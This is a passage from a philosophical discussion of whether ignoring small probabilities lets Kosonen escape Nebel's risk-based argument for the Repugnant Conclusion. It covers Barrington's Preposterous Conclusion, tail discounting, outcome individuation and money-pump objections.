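To show that Weak Pareto fails, Kosonen also needs a claim about which gambles are better overall. Many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion accept *Superiority*, the view that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre ones. Kosonen extends this idea to gambles. Let q be the smallest probability that we should not ignore. According to *Risky Non-Repugnance*, if the probability of getting at least one excellent life is q or more, that gamble is better than any number of guaranteed mediocre lives.

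This is a strong claim, because if q is one in a trillion, it implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single excellent life is better than any number of certain lives worth living. Kosonen notes that the principle seems acceptable in some cases, such as when the alternative is any number of ten-second lives, each containing one barely positive emotion. But our reaction to that example may depend on how short the lives are, and the mediocre lives in Nebel's argument need not be short. Kosonen adds that q may be higher than one in a trillion, and that it is by definition a chance we should pay attention to. But we can pay attention to a chance and still find that something else outweighs it.

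The rest of Kosonen's defence compares her view with Expected Total Utilitarianism, which ranks prospects by their expected total well-being. Expected Total Utilitarianism implies what she calls the *Risky Very Repugnant Conclusion*, which says that for any number of certain excellent lives, there is a better prospect that is certain to produce many terrible lives and has a small chance of also producing a vast number of barely good ones. Suppose one option guarantees 10 billion people at well-being level 100. The other guarantees 10 billion people at level −100, with a one-in-a-million chance that a further group will exist at level 1. If that group would contain more than two quintillion people, the second option has the higher expected total, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing but terrible lives.

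Kosonen finds Risky Non-Repugnance easy to accept by comparison, but concedes that views that imply it may have even worse implications elsewhere. An opponent of the Repugnant Conclusion can also avoid both principles. On some versions of Superiority, each additional life of a given quality adds less value than the last, and the total value approaches a limit that is higher for excellent lives than for mediocre ones. Enough excellent lives are then better than any number of mediocre lives, but a gamble on excellent lives may be better than any number of mediocre lives only if its probability of success is high.

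### Many couples with the same choice

In *Iterated Sally's Parents' Choice*, Kosonen's counterexample to Nebel's induction, a great many couples each choose between A and Z for a different possible child. Under A, each child independently has a chance p of an excellent life and otherwise never exists. If n couples choose A, the chance that none of the children gets an excellent life is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

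Suppose that q is one in a million and p is one in a billion:

| Couples | Chance of at least one excellent life if all choose A | Better for each child | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | Z | Z |
| 1,000 | 0.0000009999995 | Z | Z |
| 1,001 | 0.0000010009995 | Z | A |

Each child's own chance stays at one in a billion, which we should ignore, so Z is better for each child however many couples there are. With 1,000 couples, the combined chance is also just small enough to ignore, so Z is better overall. With one more couple, the combined chance is too large to ignore, and A becomes better overall by Risky Non-Repugnance.

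Both prospects are egalitarian in Nebel's sense, since everyone who exists is equally well off and all the possible children have the same chances. According to Kosonen, Nebel's induction leaves out the fact that each additional person's chance adds to the others'. It may seem odd that such a small difference in probability could reverse the ranking, and Kosonen suggests that the threshold may be vague.

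The example needs only a weaker claim than Risky Non-Repugnance, namely that a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life is better than 1,001 certain mediocre lives. Even this weaker claim is debatable, because if all 1,001 couples choose A, there will almost certainly be no children. Someone who thinks it better that the 1,001 children exist will not accept the counterexample.

Parfit listed ignoring tiny chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He thought we may usually ignore them, but not when the stakes are very high, when we may affect a very large number of people, or when people will take the same chance very many times. Kosonen's treatment of the couples is consistent with his point about large numbers, since the chances count once they add up. Unlike Parfit, Kosonen would still ignore a single person's tiny chance when that person has a great deal at stake.

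Total utilitarians who ignore small probabilities also have to reject the inductive step, although they accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that a mediocre life is worth 2 and an excellent life is worth 3 billion. With 1,000 couples, A is worth 0 and Z is worth 2,000. With 1,001 couples, A has an expected value of about 3,003 and Z is worth 2,002, so A is better overall. Z remains better for each child, because each child's chance of an excellent life under A is still too small to count. Without discounting, A would be worth 3 to each child and Z only 2, so there would be no conflict. The conflict comes from ignoring small probabilities and does not depend on Superiority.

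### Nebel's lottery

Kosonen notes that the chances in Nebel's own argument are not independent. Under the Lottery, it is certain that exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan will have an excellent life. This makes the gap between each person's chance and the chance that someone will have an excellent life even greater. With the threshold still at one in a million, suppose that the Lottery picks one person out of 1,001,000 to have an excellent life and that the others never exist. Each person's chance is slightly less than one in a million, so we should ignore it, and a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each of them. But the chance that *someone* will have an excellent life is 1. Barrington (2022) describes Kosonen's reply this way in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, then attacks the combined view.

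The induction also fails much sooner when the chances are mutually exclusive. Suppose only two of the possible people remain, with the same chances as before. The chance that one of them will have an excellent life is about two in a million, which is above the threshold. By Risky Non-Repugnance, the gamble is better overall than two certain mediocre lives, although it is worse for each person. Weak Pareto therefore fails with two possible people, even though it holds with one.

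An opponent of the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't need Risky Non-Repugnance to resist the full Lottery. The full Lottery guarantees 10 billion excellent lives, and Superiority can rank these above any number of mediocre lives without any claim about risk. Discounting adds an explanation of how Z could still be better for each person.

The explanation works only if each person's chance is small enough to ignore. Suppose that being certain to live at level 2 is better for a person than having a one-in-a-hundred chance of living at level 100 and otherwise never existing. This is true if we compare expected welfare and count nonexistence as zero. A lottery that gives excellent lives to 10 billion out of a trillion possible people gives each of the trillion that chance, so Z is better for each. One in a hundred is not negligible, so discounting does not explain why Z should be worse overall. Nebel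 could restrict Weak Pareto to prospects without negligible chances and still derive the Repugnant Conclusion. Francis's argument from R1 to R6 raises the same difficulty, because it gives each person about a one-in-10,000 chance of an excellent life.

To close this gap, a defender of Kosonen's solution has to say that, for one person too, a chance of q or more of an excellent life is better than the certainty of a mediocre one. Kosonen states such a principle in a footnote, as a relative of Risky Non-Repugnance, but does not use it as a premise. If the threshold were one in a million, parents would have to prefer, for their child's sake, a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life to a guaranteed mediocre one. This is less reckless than preferring any chance of an excellent life, however small, but most parents would still find it reckless.

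### Celebratory gunfire

Kosonen has a second argument against Ex Ante Pareto, the wider family of principles on which a prospect that is better for everyone beforehand is better overall. In *Celebratory Gunfire*, someone at a celebration shoots into the air in a crowded area, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's risk is small enough to ignore. For instance, if there are two million people and a 90% chance that the bullet hits one of them, each person's risk is 0.45 in a million.

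If we ignore that risk, the shot is better for each person, because only the excitement counts. But it is worse overall, because someone will probably be seriously injured, and a few seconds of excitement cannot make up for that. Someone who accepted both Probability Discounting and Ex Ante Pareto would have to approve of the shot, and of arbitrarily severe harms for little benefit, if enough people shared the risk. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities should give up Ex Ante Pareto, including Weak Pareto for Equal Risk.

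The example supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Although Kosonen does not discuss the difficulty, the person hit by the bullet ends up far worse off than everyone else. The shot is therefore not egalitarian in Nebel's sense, even though everyone faces the same risk, and Weak Pareto does not apply to it. (A footnote in Kosonen's thesis suggests that equal chances or equal outcomes might be enough, but Nebel's definition requires both.)

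Making the injury affect everyone would not help. If the same people are certain to exist and always end up equally well off, a harm affects all of them or none of them. Each person's risk of harm then equals the risk that anyone is harmed, so we must either ignore both risks or count both. In an egalitarian prospect, these risks can differ only if some people might not exist.

A variant of the example meets Nebel's conditions. Imagine a million possible people, a fair coin and two options. If the coin lands heads, all of them will have mediocre lives under either option, but the first option adds a few seconds of pleasure to each life. If the coin lands tails, the first option creates one of the million, picked at random, to live in agony, while the second creates nobody. Each person's risk of agony is one in two million, which is below the threshold, so the first option is better for each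 of them. Since both options are also egalitarian, Weak Pareto ranks the first above the second, despite an even chance that someone will live in agony. People who ignore small probabilities therefore have a reason, independent of Risky Non-Repugnance, to reject Nebel's principle.

### What parents may choose

If an option can be better for each person but worse overall, someone choosing for one person may have reason to choose differently from someone choosing for everyone. Kosonen thinks that Sally's parents may choose Z even if a great many other couples face the same choice, because they are concerned with their future child's welfare and are not trying to make the world as good as possible. The same applies when people try to benefit their friends or themselves. Kosonen accepts this gap between what is good for individuals and what is good overall as a drawback of Probability Discounting.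 With 1,001 couples, each couple may choose the certain mediocre life for their own child, but an official choosing for all of them, and aiming to make the world as good as possible, would have to choose the gamble.

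## What ignoring small probabilities costs

Kosonen's solution combines Probability Discounting with Superiority. Barrington argues that anyone who accepts both must accept a conclusion much worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. This *Preposterous Conclusion* is that, for any number of people, near-certainty of arbitrarily horrible lives is better than near-certainty of arbitrarily good ones.

### From a small gamble to near-certain hell

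The argument starts with one possible person and a threshold of one in a million, so we ignore only smaller chances. Lives at level 80 or above count as excellent. Prospect A gives the person a one-in-a-million chance of a life at level 80, and otherwise she never exists. Prospect Z guarantees her a mediocre life. By Risky Non-Repugnance, A is better than Z. Barrington then makes a series of changes that favour Z, but none of them alters this ranking.

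The first change moves some probability into a new state that is just unlikely enough to ignore. In that state, Z gives the person a life at welfare level 80 and A gives her nothing. The two prospects now offer almost exactly the same chance of an excellent life, and Z guarantees at least a mediocre life as well. But if we ignore the new state, only A offers any chance of an excellent life. We therefore have to turn down a guaranteed life worth living for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of an excellent one.

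Next, Z's guaranteed life rises from mediocre to 79.9, which makes no difference because 79.9 is still not excellent. The outcomes in the ignored state can be as extreme as we like, so A can give hell (−100) there and Z heaven (100). In the most likely state, A can give a life at −100 instead of no life. That state is far too probable to ignore, but neither prospect produces an excellent life in it, so A still ranks above Z.

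Finally, Barrington increases the number of ignored states to a million. The lives in them differ slightly in quality, so that nobody can merge the states into a single likely one.

| Prospect | State 1 (probability 0.000999) | State 2 (probability 0.000001) | A million other states (probability 0.000000999 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 80 | about −100 |
| Z | 79.9 | 79.9 | about 100 |

A now has a 0.999999 chance of hell, while Z has a 0.999 chance of heaven and otherwise gives a very good life. But under discounting, each of the million states is too unlikely to count, and A is better because only A offers an excellent life in the two states that remain.

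To extend the result to populations, Barrington puts the same huge number of people into every outcome except A's outcome in state 2, which contains 10 billion lives at 80. Ten billion stands for the number of excellent lives that is better than any number of lesser ones. The additional people don't change the ranking, because their states are too unlikely to count or their lives are not excellent, so near-certain hell for all of them still ranks above near-certain heaven.

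### Which assumption is to blame

Barrington presents these results as problems with combining the two views, but each view causes serious trouble by itself.

If we ignore no probabilities and give the chance of an excellent life absolute priority, we must prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80, and hell otherwise, to a guaranteed life at 79.9. This follows from an extreme form of Superiority. Kosonen's version concerns excellent and mediocre lives and leaves open how much terrible lives count. A tiny chance of a life at 80 also need not outrank a certain life at 79.9 if the value of additional lives approaches a limit.

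An obvious fix is to give the same priority to avoiding horrible lives, say those at −80 or below. Barrington replies that the problem returns for lives at −79.9. If we extend the priority to every life not worth living, we cannot accept a one-in-a-million risk of a slightly bad life in exchange for a near-certainty of a very good one.

The next case keeps the discounting but drops Superiority. A total utilitarian ignores each state with a probability below one in a million. The million ignored states stay as they are, but A now gives 81 and Z gives 80 in the other two. The total utilitarian has to rank A first because it gives one extra point in states with a combined probability of one in a thousand, even though A still brings a 0.999 chance of hell and Z a 0.999 chance of heaven.

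In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes two military commanders who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Both want to test a missile, and both ignore any state with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of killing 100 civilians. Doris's has a 0.002 chance of killing 99 and a 0.002 chance of killing 101. Boris is not permitted to run the test, but Doris is, because each of her two bad states falls below the threshold. If the risk of killing civilians were divided among enough such states, a commander could ignore it however large it was.

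### Adding up the chances

The best reply on Kosonen's behalf is that we should consider Z's total chance of an excellent life instead of checking states one at a time. That total is 0.999, which nobody would ignore. Barrington concedes in a footnote that an approach based on this total would avoid the problem with the million states, but adds that it is unclear how such an approach would stop tiny chances of excellent lives from counting, and that careful versions of discounting always apply to states.

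Kosonen's thesis describes a careful version that does not. Under *Tail Discounting*, we rank a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off probability equal to the threshold at each end, and average over the rest. In the table above, A's only excellent life lies in the best millionth of its outcomes, so we cut it off and are left with hell. Almost everything that remains of Z is heaven, so Z is far better, with or without Superiority. The two commanders also get the same answer, because cutting off the worst 0.003 leaves each of them with a 0.001 chance of killing civilians.

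Tail Discounting still supports Kosonen's case against Weak Pareto. In the earlier example, each couple's child has a one-in-a-billion chance of an excellent life. If a mediocre life is worth 2 and an excellent life 3 billion, a certain mediocre life is better for each child, because the chance of an excellent life lies within the top slice that Tail Discounting cuts off. With n couples, the chance that at least one child has an excellent life is about n in a billion, and Tail Discounting cuts off 1,000 in a billion. The gamble is then worth about 3n − 3,000 and the mediocre lives 2n, so above about 3,000 couples the gamble is better overall, even though it is worse for each child.

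But the reply blocks only the last step of the argument for the Preposterous Conclusion. If A's chance of an excellent life is raised slightly above the threshold in the version with a single ignored state, discounting removes only part of that chance but all of Z's. Someone who gives excellent lives absolute priority must then still prefer near-certain hell to a near-certain life at 79.9. A defender of Kosonen's solution therefore needs a milder form of Superiority as well as a better form of discounting.

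### What counts as one outcome

The simplest form of discounting, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, ignores each outcome with a negligible probability and averages over the others. It faces the *outcome individuation problem*. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, every one has a negligible probability. For example, if every pattern of raindrops is a different outcome, each possible result of leaving the umbrella at home is too unlikely to count.

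Kosonen does not apply this problem to Nebel's lottery, but her solution depends on how we resolve it there. Suppose the Lottery gives one of 1,001,000 possible people a wonderful life, and the threshold is one in a million. If we tell outcomes apart by who exists, each has a probability just below the threshold. We should then ignore all of them, which leaves no wonderful life to weigh against Z's mediocre lives. If we tell outcomes apart by their value, there is only one outcome, a single wonderful life, and it is certain.

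Kosonen's solution requires us to distinguish outcomes by their value. Her general rule for distinguishing outcomes allows this, because it treats two outcomes as different only if we prefer one to the other. By the Same-Number Equality Claim, we have no reason to prefer one winner to another, so outcomes that differ only in who wins can count as the same.

But value alone will not always solve the problem. Suppose that the Lottery also draws the winner's well-being at random from two million slightly different levels, all of them wonderful. Each level has a negligible probability, although a wonderful life is still certain. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game with the same structure, in which the player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, yet each payoff is too improbable to count.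 Tail Discounting gives sensible answers in both cases, because cutting off the ends leaves most of the range.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues from examples of this kind that people who ignore small probabilities face a dilemma. They need a procedure for recognising the improbable outcomes that should count. According to Cibinel, any such procedure produces either circular preferences or fanatical verdicts, in which tiny chances of enormous value dominate, as they do for people who maximise expected value. Cibinel also applies the dilemma to Tail Discounting and to thresholds that vary with the context.

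### Choosing the worse prospect

The simpler forms of discounting also conflict with *Statewise Dominance*, the principle that a prospect is better if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. On Naive Discounting, a negligible chance of $1 million is no better than getting nothing. Kosonen shows that letting negligible outcomes break ties is not enough to fix this, using an example in which the threshold is 0.03.

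| Prospect | Probability 0.49 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| W | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

W pays $90 more than V in one state and the same in all the others. But the total chance of $100 is below the threshold under both, so we ignore that outcome and rescale the remaining probabilities. V is then worth about $5.05 and W $5. Since these values differ, the tie-breaker does not apply, and the extra $90 causes W to rank below V.

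Ignoring states instead of outcomes can also make our preferences cyclic, if we divide up the states separately for each pair of prospects. Suppose we ignore states with probabilities below 0.02. A 0.02 chance of $1,000 is better than a certain $10. A certain $10 is better than a 0.01 chance of $1,000 with $1 otherwise, because we ignore the chance of the large prize. But that last prospect is better than the first, because the first does better only in a state with a probability of 0.01, which we ignore. Anyone who accepts such cycles has given up transitivity, which Nebel's argument relies on even in Sally's case.

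We could divide up the states in a single way for all the available options, but then adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. If we instead compare each prospect with doing nothing, we again get violations of Statewise Dominance.

Tail Discounting and *Stochastic Discounting* both give the right answer about V and W. Stochastic Discounting replaces negligible extremes with the largest gain or loss that we have a non-negligible chance of equalling or exceeding. But both views conflict with *Independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same third prospect in the same proportion.

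### The money pump

Kosonen's example of the conflict starts from an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Having nothing is clearly better than this gamble. Now put each of them into a ticket that pays $1 with a probability of 0.98:

| Ticket | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gamble | lose $1 million | $1 | $1 |
| With nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 |

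Let the threshold be 0.02. On Stochastic Discounting, we ignore the loss, so the ticket with the gamble is worth 99 cents and the ticket with nothing is worth 98. Tail Discounting gives the same ranking with a threshold of 0.01. The gamble is worse than nothing, but on both views including it makes the ticket better, and this would be so even if the loss were a billion dollars.

A trader can exploit these preferences. Suppose someone owns the ticket with the gamble. The trader offers to exchange it for an identical ticket on which every result is half a cent worse. He adds that if the owner refuses and ends up facing the gamble, he will let the owner replace the gamble with nothing. The owner knows he would accept that second offer, so refusing now would leave him with a ticket with nothing in place of the gamble, which is worth 98 cents to him. The trader's ticket is worth about 98.5 cents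 to him, so he takes it. He is now half a cent worse off in every state than if he had refused both offers.

The owner could protect himself by resolving in advance to keep the gamble. But he would then have to go through with an even chance of losing $1 million to win a dollar, when he could walk away at no cost. Kosonen considers this untenable. She also points out that, even with no trader involved, he would commit himself to the gamble beforehand if he could.

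One chapter after presenting her solution to Nebel's paradox, Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine discounting as a theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue one's ends. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), she likewise concludes that the money pump for Independence makes discounting less plausible. This matters for Sally as well as for gamblers, because what is better for her depends on what a fully rational agent ought to prefer on her behalf.

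Kosonen notes that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility are also open to money pumps, at least when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends the ordinary refusal to let tiny chances of enormous value dominate our choices, and argues that the more general difficulties for this attitude also affect its fanatical opponents. This partly supports ignoring small probabilities, but it does not make the preference for the ticket with the gamble any more reasonable.

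### Where to draw the line

Defenders of discounting have chosen very different thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1/10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet proposed 1/144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton treats 50 tails in a row as negligible, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion, but he lets each person choose their own. Kosonen doubts that this is reasonable in ethics, where the question is which prospects are better.

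Both high and low thresholds cause problems for Kosonen's solution. At Buffon's high threshold, we would ignore a one-in-20,000 risk that someone will live in agony. At Monton's low threshold, Risky Non-Repugnance is even harder to accept than at one in a trillion, and Nebel can more easily build the lottery from chances that are too large to ignore.

Barrington argues that making the threshold vague, as Kosonen suggests, does not help. In classical logic, there must still be some probability that we ignore and a slightly larger one that we don't, even if no particular pair is definitely the right one. In the same way, there must be a largest number of hairs a man can have and still be bald. Someone could reject classical logic for vague terms, but that is a large further commitment.

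Parfit warned against ignoring tiny chances that affect very many people, so he would object to any fixed threshold in such cases. Kosonen adds up the couples' chances but treats the total as zero until it reaches the threshold, so she ignores the combined chance of the first 1,000 couples.

### Comparisons without risk

Discounting can block Nebel's argument only because that argument relies on uncertain prospects. The original mere addition paradox compares populations that are certain to exist, so there are no small probabilities to ignore. Someone who accepts its premises must still accept the Repugnant Conclusion, whatever the threshold for ignoring probabilities.

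Discounting small probabilities does not by itself give anyone a reason to reject the Repugnant Conclusion, since a total utilitarian who discounts them still accepts it. Rejecting it requires a view such as Superiority and a reason to reject one of the premises of the mere addition paradox.
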